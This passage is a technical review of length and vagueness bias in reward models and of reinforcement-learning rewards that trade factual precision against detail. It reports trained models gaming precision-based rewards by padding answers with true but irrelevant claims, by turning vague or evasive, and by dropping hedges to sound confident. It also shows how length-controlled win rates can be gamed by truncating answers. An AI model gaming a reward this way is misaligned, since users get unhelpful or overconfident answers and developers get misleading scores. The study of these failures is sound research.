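An experimenter can separate the effect of length from that of information by lengthening an answer without changing its content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to strengthen one feature at a time, including length and vagueness. GPT-4o then rewrote each result to weaken the same feature, so that both answers in a pair were rewrites. For each feature, they compared four reward models' choices on 100 pairs with the majority view of three people.

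The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, and people chose it in 33.7%. Hu and colleagues found that people strongly prefer detailed answers, but in their study GPT-4 was told to cover the topic thoroughly. Here, GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else. Together, the results suggest that people like extra information but dislike extra words, and that reward models are worse than people at telling the two apart.

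The separation wasn't perfect. In one example, a sentence on the benefits of exercise got longer partly because it added a new detail, that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day. People also agreed less about length than about any other feature, so the human figure is somewhat noisy.

When two answers differed in vagueness, the reward models chose the vaguer one about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. One question asked how researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions. People preferred an answer that explained particular techniques, while a reward model preferred one that listed headings such as "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges" with little under them. Three language models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also differed most from human preferences on length and vagueness.

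The human labels in the vagueness test deserve some caution because the labellers knew the experiment's purpose. The questions required knowledge of language-processing research, so Bharadwaj and colleagues labelled these pairs themselves instead of hiring outsiders. They agreed well with each other.

The test also covers only one kind of vagueness. GPT-4o was asked to write a vague version that touched on many aspects of the topic without much detail, and a specific version that explored one aspect at about the same length. Reward models that prefer breadth to depth won't necessarily prefer "born in the 1890s" to "born on 24 July 1897", so the result is weak evidence of whether they would reward a model for stating a single uncertain claim less precisely.

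A possible cause is the training data, which may contain few examples of answers rejected for being vague. Bharadwaj and colleagues added such examples by making rejected answers vaguer and retraining the reward models to prefer the original winners. The share of pairs in which the models chose the vague answer fell by 30 percentage points, and their disagreement with people fell by 23 points. The same method applied to length reduced choices of the longer answer by 15 points, but disagreement with people fell by only 3 points, well within the margin of error.

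### Reward models that prefer short answers

By 2026, developers had been trying to remove length bias for several years, and some newer reward models had acquired the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where an answer can become longer and still be correct. Each problem had a concise correct solution of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184, and a verbose correct one of about 477. An unbiased reward model should prefer the concise and verbose correct solutions to the incorrect one equally often.

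Fein and colleagues then removed the length signal from inside each reward model, which turns an answer into a long list of numbers before scoring it. They averaged these lists separately for verbose and concise correct solutions, took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length, and removed that component from every answer's list before scoring. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct solution before and after the change.

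| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa's 83.7% score came almost entirely from length rather than skill at mathematics. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct and incorrect solutions were about equally long, or on verbose solutions without the length signal.

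The four newer models could judge the mathematics, but they did worse when the correct solution was verbose. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 25 points, which means it often preferred a short wrong solution to a long right one. The four models' developers had selected training data to discourage verbosity, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. A small language model wrote the verbose solutions, so some of them may also have been worse. But removing the length signal closed about three-quarters of the gap for three of the four models, so length was probably the main cause for those three. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the gap only shrank from 7.5 points to 5.5.

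A reward model that is biased against length in mathematics can still score longer answers higher elsewhere. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores had a correlation of 0.27 with length, and removing the length signal raised it slightly to 0.31. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, if the longer answers were better. For DeBERTa, the same step reduced the correlation from 0.61 to 0.07.

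The correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Its practical benefit was also modest in the one test on mathematics. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to a problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. A large bias on specially constructed pairs may therefore matter less when the candidates are ordinary answers from one model, which differ less in length.

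Language models used as judges also vary. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges, one of them a Llama model, favoured answers with added filler, while Claude mildly preferred the shorter versions and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the shorter version was a truncated answer, every judge preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o could therefore reward completeness without rewarding filler. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, but warns that the result may not hold for other tasks or grading instructions. Anyone who uses a preference model in training therefore has to measure the size and direction of its length bias on their own task.

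### Excess length in chatbots

If preference models reward length, some of that extra length should appear in chatbots' answers. YapBench, a benchmark by Borisov and colleagues, measures how many characters a chatbot writes beyond the shortest sufficient answer. Its prompts are questions with a one-phrase answer, requests for one line of code, and unclear messages such as "help", to which a chatbot should reply with a brief question. The overall score is the average of the three groups' median excess lengths.

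GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, was the most concise overall, with 23 extra characters. GPT-5.2 had 87, or 90 when it reasoned first. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Jupiter", while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 added facts about the planet's size.

How much a model pads its answers depends on the request, and so does length bias in judges. GLM-4.7 typically added 2 characters to a line of code but 139 to its replies to unclear messages. GPT-5 was the tersest model on factual questions, with a median of 8.5 extra characters, but it wasn't among the ten tersest overall.

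Newer models were slightly wordier on average, but the correlation between release date and excess length was only 0.21 across 57 models, which could be chance. The published results stop at the end of 2025. Borisov and colleagues didn't compare models before and after preference training, so they can't tell how much of the excess length came from that training.

They also did not check whether the answers were correct. For a score that rewards both completeness and accuracy, correctness matters more than length. The extra facts about Jupiter were true, so a grader that counts supported claims would reward them, even though the user had asked only for a name.

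### When a preference model supplies half the reward

These experiments all tested judges of overall quality. None measured how a score based on factual precision and recall responds to length, so they don't show that such scores share the bias. They are relevant because developers often combine a factual score with a preference model's rating of helpfulness, and any bias in that rating then changes which claims raise the combined score.

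A simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose the factual half of the reward uses the fixed penalty of t/(1 − t) points per wrong claim, which puts the break-even confidence at t. Now let the preference model add b points for each extra claim, right or wrong, because the answer looks more thorough. Adding a claim with probability p of being right raises the expected reward when

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) + b > 0, which means p > t − b · (1 − t).

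With t at 50% and b at 0.2, the break-even confidence falls to 40%, so the model gains by adding some claims that are more likely wrong than right. If the preference model penalizes length and b is −0.2, the break-even confidence rises to 60%, and leaving out some claims that are probably right increases the reward. A higher t makes the reward less sensitive to this bias: with t at 90%, a bonus of 0.2 lowers the break-even confidence only to 88%.

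In practice, b won't be constant. The win rates for GPT-4's five length ranges suggest that extra text helps a short answer a lot and harms a very long one. A developer who tests the combined reward only on short answers could therefore misjudge how it scores long ones.

Preference models can also work against honesty by penalizing doubt. Fein and colleagues compared answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When an answer was wrong, the reward models usually preferred the version without the hedge. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. A language model trained on such a reward would learn to sound sure even when it wasn't.

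Removing the hedging signal, by the same method as for length, eliminated the average drop in accuracy. The reward models still tended to favour a plain answer on questions they could judge correctly, but they more often accepted a hedge on questions they couldn't. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found that a length penalty in training made a model's answers shorter but also more overconfident, and less accurate on open-ended questions. Developers who correct only for length may therefore leave the bias towards plain answers in place or make it worse.

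## What reinforcement learning does when completeness and accuracy are both rewarded

The break-even confidence for adding a claim under F1@K is low until an answer has K supported claims, and then it jumps. A model trained on this score should therefore add more claims until it has K supported ones, and become more selective only after that.

### An early test with F1@K

*FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) trained three small open models on labels derived from F1@K, with K = 100. A whole answer counted as good if it scored above 0.75, and a sentence counted as good only if Wikipedia supported every claim in it. The training method, a relative of DPO that doesn't need paired examples, raises the probability of text labeled good and lowers the probability of text labeled bad. The table gives averages on LongFact, with an instruction added to the prompts to provide as much detail as possible.

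| Model | Claims per answer | Precision | F1@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 66.8 → 135.1 | 77.4% → 79.6% | 61.7 → 86.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 81.5 → 106.7 | 74.4% → 78.3% | 66.9 → 82.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 121.5 → 132.6 | 71.9% → 78.5% | 80.0 → 87.3 |

The two models that started below 100 claims added the most claims, while Llama 3, which started above 100, added few and gained the most precision. This is roughly what the arithmetic predicts. Gemma's precision rose slightly, but it wrote twice as much, so its unsupported claims rose from about 15 to about 28 per answer.

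The cut-off of 0.75 also encouraged longer answers. A flawless answer with 60 claims scores exactly 0.75, so it counted as bad, while an answer with 130 claims and 40 errors scores at least 0.78 and counted as good. The sentence labels worked against this, since without them one round of training left Gemma with 73.3% precision instead of 78.4%. When Huang and Chen left out the factual data and trained Gemma only on general preferences, F1@100 still rose to 68.9 while precision fell to 69.9%, which might be expected if those preferences favour length.

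### A reward with three terms

Chen and colleagues, who rejected K as arbitrary, built a different two-sided reward and used it for reinforcement learning. If an answer has F supported claims out of T, its reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W.

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims. The second term rewards the detail level, and its logarithm makes the fifth supported claim worth more than the fiftieth. In the third term, W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The designer sets the weights λ and μ. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

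Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,000 factual questions that another model wrote in the style of real users' requests. For 3,000 of them, Llama wrote ten answers each, reasoning before each answer, and was then trained on the one with the highest precision. The other 4,000 were used for reinforcement learning. Llama wrote four answers to each question, and the algorithm raised the probability of those that scored above the average of the four. This required a fast grader, so Chen and colleagues rewrote VeriScore to check an answer in under 5 seconds instead of about 2 minutes.

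During training, the judge was the original Llama model, which wrote its own answer and compared it with the trained model's. For the final tests, the original VeriScore software counted the claims, and GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. Using different graders makes it less likely that the gains come from one grader's quirks, but the training and test versions of VeriScore count claims the same way, so they probably miss the same problems.

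### Higher scores and worse answers

To see what each term did, Chen and colleagues trained separate models with different terms switched on. The results are averages over six sets of prompts:

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
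| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail together raised precision from 45.0% to 74.5% and the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 38.3. But the judge preferred the trained model's answers only 36.9% of the time, the lowest win rate in the table.

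F1@K would not have revealed the problem, because it ranks the least preferred model, the one trained on precision and detail, first. A rough calculation from the averages, with K at 32, gives that model 0.88, compared with 0.81 for the one trained on precision and relevance and 0.61 for the original model.

Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found that the model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. In an extreme example from one of their early experiments, someone asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were "not readily available", and offered many correct facts about immigration law instead.

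Suppose such an answer contains two supported claims about Wildes. With λ at 0.01 and no relevance term, it earns 2/3 for precision and 0.01 for detail, for a total of 0.68. Adding 30 correct claims about immigration law raises the total to 1.00. Nearly all of the increase comes from the precision term, because the 1 in the denominator matters less as the number of claims grows. If one of the two original claims had been wrong, the extra claims would also have reduced that error's effect on the score.

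### Which extra claims pay

The break-even confidence shows why the model padded its answers instead of guessing. If the model adds a claim that has probability p of being right, its expected precision term becomes (F + p)/(T + 2). The detail term rises by λ · log((F + 2)/(F + 1)) if the claim is right, and stays the same if it's wrong. Ignoring relevance, the claim raises the expected reward when

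p > [F/(T + 1)] / [1 + λ · (T + 2) · log((F + 2)/(F + 1))].

An answer with 29 supported claims out of 40 is close to the average for the model trained on precision and relevance. For that answer, the break-even confidence with natural logarithms is 0.71 without the detail term, 0.70 with λ at 0.01 and 0.62 with λ at 0.1. Under F1@K with K at 64, it is 0.28. A guess therefore needs a much higher chance of being correct to raise this reward than to raise F1@K, and the small detail weight barely lowers that threshold.

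The results fit this. The model trained on precision and detail made 8.3 more supported claims per answer than the model trained on precision alone, and only 0.4 more unsupported ones. With all three terms in use, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 added 11.4 supported claims and 4.2 unsupported ones, so a smaller share of the added claims was supported.

A 70% confidence threshold keeps out most guesses about Wildes, but a model can easily meet it by changing the subject to something it knows well. The user can learn nothing useful from the extra claims even if they are true and the model is confident in them. Neither calibration nor a heavier penalty for errors would help, because this padding contains hardly any errors.

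Even the model Chen and colleagues recommend, which they trained on precision and relevance, may show traces of the same habit. On FACTORY's hard prompts, where the original Llama was least accurate, precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2. The win rate on these prompts was 47.1%, the lowest of the six sets. The reward did not contain the correct facts, so the model could hardly have learned that many obscure ones from it. Reasoning may have helped the model recall some of them, but part of the gain seems likely to come from making easier claims.

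In a published sample answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York, training removed invented facts but added repetition. The original model made up a founder and a figure for annual emergency visits. The trained model left out both and described the emergency department only as one of the busiest in the city, but it gave the hospital's address and its founding in 1736 twice each.

### Why precision alone didn't shorten answers

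Chen and colleagues say in their introduction that a model rewarded only for factuality learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers, but their ablation doesn't show this. The model trained on precision alone made about 40 claims per answer instead of 46, but the whole reduction came from unsupported claims, while supported ones rose from 23.5 to 30.0.

One possible reason is the 1 in the denominator. With plain precision, a response with one correct claim scores the same as a response with fifty. With F/(T + 1), one correct claim scores 0.50, ten score 0.91 and thirty score 0.97. The added 1 removes the incentive to write a single sentence, but gives little incentive to go from ten claims to forty.

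The starting point probably matters more. Before reinforcement learning, the model had trained on the most precise of ten answers to each question, with no control for length. That step alone cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5, so selecting for precision did make answers less detailed, but before reinforcement learning began. If the precision-only model started from there, as the recommended model did, reinforcement learning then raised its detail level by about 70%.

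Padding is a third possibility. A model can raise its precision by dropping doubtful claims or by adding safe ones, and the win rate of 43.5% suggests that this model added some safe ones. Which of these a model learns to do may depend on the answers it happens to produce during training. The model trained on precision and detail reached a higher precision than the one trained on precision alone, so training on precision alone can't have found the answers that score best on precision. Training went through the questions only once, and longer training might have given a different result. Repeating the run with F/T, from the same starting point, would show how much the smoothing matters.

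### What the relevance term repaired

Adding the relevance term to precision raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by 1.6 points. The number of claims per answer barely changed, from 40.1 to 39.8, so the term seems to have affected which claims the model made more than how many. With μ at 0.1, beating the reference answer adds as much reward as ten points of precision, so the more relevant of two equally precise answers usually gets the higher reward.

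With all three reward terms and λ, the weight on detail, set to 0.01, the model made 13% more supported claims than without the detail term and still won 51.8% of the time. With λ at 0.1, it made 44.2 supported claims, 88% more than the original model, but its win rate fell to 45.7% because the detail term outweighed the relevance term.

The averages in the table show how sensitive the outcome is to the weights. The model with the higher detail weight had 0.011 lower precision than the model trained on precision and relevance, and its lower win rate took another 0.009 off its reward. At λ = 0.1, its extra supported claims added 0.041, so its overall reward was higher. At λ = 0.01, they would have added only 0.004, and the same answers would have received a lower reward than the other model's. These figures are approximate because the judge in the final tests wasn't the one that set the rewards.

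The judge is also a weak point. It compares each answer with one by the original model, so once an answer beats that reference, the reward term doesn't increase if relevance improves further. Chen and colleagues didn't have people check the answers, citing the cost, which an earlier estimate put at $4 per answer. A win rate above 50% is evidence only that the answers didn't get worse by GPT-4o's standards.

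### Pairs of equal length

Chen and colleagues also trained a model with DPO, and here they did control for length. They took ten answers to each question and chose the pair with the largest gap in precision, provided that the gap was more than 10 percentage points and that

|1 − (length of preferred answer)/(length of rejected answer)| ≤ 0.1.

If the rejected answer has 300 words, the preferred one must have between 270 and 330. Dropping every question for which no pair met both conditions left 3,700 pairs. The length rule is needed because a more precise answer is often a shorter one that leaves out the errors. Without the rule, DPO can train the model to favor short answers, and its answers then become much shorter.

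The rule seems to have worked against that shortcut. The DPO model averaged 25.7 supported claims, more than the original Llama, and its precision of 67.8% was almost the same as the recommended model's. But its win rate was only 37.8%. Two answers of the same length can still differ in how much they say about the question, and if the one with more general statements is more precise, DPO trains the model to prefer them. Even with matched lengths, a model can still game precision through padding and vagueness.

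### Rewarding only flawless answers

A stricter reward gives credit only if every claim in an answer is supported. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used one for long answers. It subtracted 0.2 if the answer was sufficient but bare, 0.1 if it had some extra information, and nothing if it was rich. It subtracted another 0.2 for formatting errors.

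The deduction for thin answers is too small to offset the risk of saying more. Suppose a bare answer needs 5 claims, a fuller one 10 and a rich one 20, and each claim is independently right with the same probability. The expected rewards are:

| Chance that each claim is right | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 98% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

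The rich answer is the best choice only for a model that is almost never wrong. Wang and colleagues started with models whose claims were right 84% to 90% of the time on FACTS Grounding and LongFact, and 19% to 29% of the time on FActScore's biographies. They report that a common failure was an "evasive strategy" of very brief or uninformative answers.

Multiplying their claim counts by their claim accuracy shows what the models gave up:

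| Model and benchmark | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, FACTS Grounding | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |
| MiMo-7B, FActScore | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, FACTS Grounding | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, FActScore | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |

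On the biographies, where most claims had been wrong, the models lost little or nothing of value. Qwen3-4B made more supported claims, although it declined about 30% of the questions. On LongFact, it lost 6 supported claims to avoid about 2 unsupported ones, which is worthwhile only if an error does at least about three times as much harm as a correct claim does good. A strict reward therefore seems to suit questions the model mostly gets wrong, but to make it leave out too many correct claims on other questions.

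Wang and colleagues tried two other ways of encouraging detail. In the first, a judge compared the answer with one from the model before training, and was told to give a point if the new answer was more informative, whether or not it was accurate. The number of claims hardly rose. The researchers suspect the old answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the shorter, more accurate new ones, despite its instruction to ignore accuracy.

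The second reward was the number of claims in the new answer divided by the number in the old one, capped at 1. It did produce longer answers late in training, but it also produced the lowest accuracy of the options tested on all three benchmarks. The ratio counts every claim, so an invented detail raises the reward as much as a real one. Chen and colleagues' detail term counts only supported claims, which may be why extra detail reduced precision so much less in their work. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether an application can tolerate more errors in exchange for more detail.

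### One verdict for the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, also used an all-or-nothing reward, which they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward, but did not split answers into claims. Their program retrieves passages from web pages collected in advance for each question, and a model checks the whole answer against them in one step. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

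Under this reward, if an answer has probability Q of passing, adding a claim that has probability c of causing a contradiction lowers the expected reward from Q to Q · (1 − c). Even a claim the model is certain of can't raise the expected reward, so the break-even confidence is in effect 100%. Correct claims about immigration law would earn nothing, because they can't make up for an error elsewhere. The reward removes the incentive to pad, but it also gives the model no reason to say more than "I don't know".

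The penalty for drifting from the original model keeps the answers informative. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward is 0 or 1 and β is small, failing answers almost disappear, and the probability of every passing answer rises by the same factor. The best model therefore answers as the original model would if its answers with detected errors were discarded.

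Short answers still become more common, because a larger share of them pass. Suppose the original model gives a 5-claim answer 10% of the time and a 20-claim answer 90% of the time. If each claim has a 99% chance of passing, short answers make up 11% of the answers that pass. That share rises to 35% if each claim has a 90% chance, and to 96% if each has a 70% chance. The model should therefore stay detailed on subjects it knows and become brief on those it doesn't, which is close to what a reader would want.

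In biographies, Qwen3-8B's claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6 after training, while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore made about 16 fewer wrong claims per answer. The table compares the training methods on the same model, and its last column gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval.

| Training | Unsupported claims in long answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
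| None | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| DPO with length-matched pairs | 53.4% | 53.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, overall quality judge | 65.4% | 55.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9% |

The VeriScore reward cut errors nearly as much as the binary one, but the win rate fell by 12.5 points. Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute this drop to the model adding correct but irrelevant information and replacing details with broad, trivially true statements. This is independent evidence, from a different family of models, for the padding in the ablation. The VeriScore reward lowered the win rate less on Qwen3-4B, from 41.7% to 38.4%.

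They also tried intermediate rewards. One gave credit for the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, and the model produced correct but less relevant statements. Another turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a cut-off at 0.5, and answer quality still suffered. Under that rule, an answer with some errors can still pass if it is padded with enough safe claims. A binary reward seems to resist padding only if a single error fails the answer.

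The binary reward can, as expected, make answers too short. In one comparison, the answers from a model trained with β at 0.001 had few errors but told the user little, while β at 0.003 prevented this. In theory the two values should lead to almost the same model, but training doesn't reach the theoretical optimum, and when β is low, the penalty does little to discourage very brief answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues nevertheless used the lower value for Qwen3-8B and the higher one for Qwen3-4B, so a setting that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

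The check for contradictions is also more lenient than a check for support. It doesn't penalize an invented detail that no retrieved passage mentions, and the collected pages are less likely to cover obscure details. The final tests required support, and the model trained with the binary reward did well on them, so it evidently didn't exploit this leniency much.

### A second group's results

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, ran both kinds of reward again as comparisons for a method of their own. They scored the models with F1@K and averaged the results over five sets of prompts:

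| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Both rewards clearly helped Llama, the model on which Chen and colleagues had developed their reward, but did little or nothing for the two smaller Qwen models. The Qwen result is hard to reconcile with the earlier results for biographies. If Qwen3-8B drops 16 wrong claims and keeps its correct ones, its F1@K should rise from about 0.31 to 0.43 with K at 26. Luo and colleagues measured 0.399 before training with the binary reward and 0.401 after it.

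Differences in training questions, settings or graders could explain the gap. F1@K can also fail to show a gain in precision if the number of supported claims falls. The size of the benefit seems to depend on more than the reward formula.

### Putting relevance inside precision

In all the claim-based rewards so far, a true but irrelevant claim raises precision, and a separate term has to offset this. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changes the definition of precision instead. Its reward, FORK, counts a sentence towards precision only if it is correct and necessary.

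Recall in FORK is the weighted share of a checklist that the answer covers. To decide what is necessary, a grader first finds the sentences that address each item on the checklist. Each item has one point of credit, which these sentences share equally, and a sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a cut-off that the grader chooses for the answer. If three sentences all give Amelia Earhart's year of birth, each gets a third of a point for that item, so repetition lowers the credit of every copy. Precision P and recall R then combine into

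F_β = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R).

When β is 1, this is the ordinary harmonic mean, and a higher β gives recall more weight. This β is unrelated to the drift penalty. An answer on Leon Wildes with one sentence about him and nineteen about immigration law would have a precision of at most 5%.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions and compared FORK with other rewards. Win rates are against the model before training.

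| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Checklist coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage, with correctness and necessity added to the checklist | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| A judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Rewarding coverage alone nearly quadrupled the length of the answers, and the judge almost never preferred them. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* when they rewarded coverage of retrieved facts without a length penalty. The answers grew long, but the reward hardly changed.

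Adding correctness and necessity to the checklist barely helped, presumably because a model could fail both and still earn the points for everything else. The harmonic mean prevents that. When Ryu and colleagues used the plain average of the two instead, precision rose slightly to 55.3%, but recall fell to 26.2%, because gains on one side could offset losses on the other.

FORK keeps most of the gain in coverage, while training on the judge's overall preference produced a similar win rate with a smaller gain in coverage. The comparison is with a small model from 2024, so a 68% win rate isn't hard to reach. A language model also judged correctness during training, apparently without retrieving evidence, so training would not penalize errors that model shares.

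FORK also depends on the checklist being complete. A language model wrote the items, and a correct fact that a patient would want counts as unnecessary and lowers the score if it isn't on the list. Necessity is also hard for graders to judge. When Ryu and colleagues asked the training grader directly which sentences were necessary, its answers correlated at only 0.53 with the majority judgment of three leading models, compared with 0.70 for correctness. The shared credits were more reliable. In a test on 40 answers, removing the 40% of sentences ranked least necessary left coverage of the checklist almost unchanged.

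## What changes when length is penalised

Developers can correct for length when they compare finished models, which changes only the ranking. They can also correct for it during training, which changes what the model writes, sometimes affecting more than the length of its answers.

### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval's judge, a version of GPT-4, estimates the probability that a model's answer beats a baseline model's answer to the same instruction. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can easily raise its win rate by writing more. The baseline, a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, had a win rate of 64.3% against its own ordinary answers when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise.

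Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = σ(m + φ · tanh(d/s) + q).

Here m is the difference in general quality between the two models, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of d, and q adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so each further increase in length has less effect. Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero, keep the other two terms, and average the predicted probabilities. If m is −0.4, the length term is 0.6 and q is zero, the model's chance of winning is 55% before the correction and 40% after.

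The table shows how the correction changes each model's win rate, depending on what the model was told about length:

| Model | Told to be concise | No extra instruction | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |

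The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the difference fell just short of conventional significance (p = 0.07).

The regression adjusts only for length. It treats padding and useful detail the same way, so it also removes credit for information that made an answer longer. It doesn't account for accuracy either, since an invented date is as long as a real one. A length-controlled win rate therefore guards against verbosity but doesn't measure honesty.

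A model can still game a score that corrects for length. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. Penalising large values of the length coefficient, φ, reduced this to 12.2%, more than three times the ordinary rate. Asking for a different length also works to some extent. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

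The correction also needs both long and short answers from each model, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. If a model always writes more than the baseline, the regression has to extrapolate the model's performance to lengths it never produced.

### Subtracting a cost per token

The simplest correction during training is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each token. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) describes an early version from Singhal and colleagues, which adds (1 − ℓ/N) · s to the reward, where ℓ is the answer's length, N is the maximum length allowed, and s is the typical spread of recent rewards. If N is 250, cutting 100 tokens raises the reward by 0.4 · s, regardless of what those tokens contained.

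When a question has one right answer, the designer can limit the reward for brevity to right answers. In the version that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, a right answer scores 1 − γℓ, where ℓ is its length in tokens and γ is a small penalty per token, and a wrong answer scores zero. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found that rewarding brevity only in right answers gave higher accuracy and shorter answers than rewarding it in all of them. If wrong answers also earn the bonus, a short wrong answer may score about as well as a long right one.

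*Think Dense, Not Long* reports that naively combining a length penalty with a reward for correctness often lowers performance. But without a penalty, answers in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) grew rapidly during training, while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length.

A long factual answer is rarely entirely right or wrong, so a rule that applies only to right answers is hard to apply to one. A flat penalty per token applies equally to padding, useful facts and words such as "probably" that indicate how far to trust a claim.

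### Rescaling rewards within a group

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the reward instead of subtracting from it. Their method, group relative reward rescaling, builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares a group of answers to the same prompt and favours those that score above average. If an answer has reward R and length ℓ, and the group's average length is ℓ̄, the new reward is

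R / (1 + α · ℓ/ℓ̄),

where α sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the group's average is 250 tokens and α is 0.33. Shortening an answer from 400 tokens to 100 raises its reward by 0.21 if R is 0.9, but by only 0.02 if R is 0.1. A subtracted penalty would raise the reward equally in both cases, so a model could gain by making bad answers short. Li and colleagues found that answers quickly shrank and the task reward fell with every subtracted penalty they tried.

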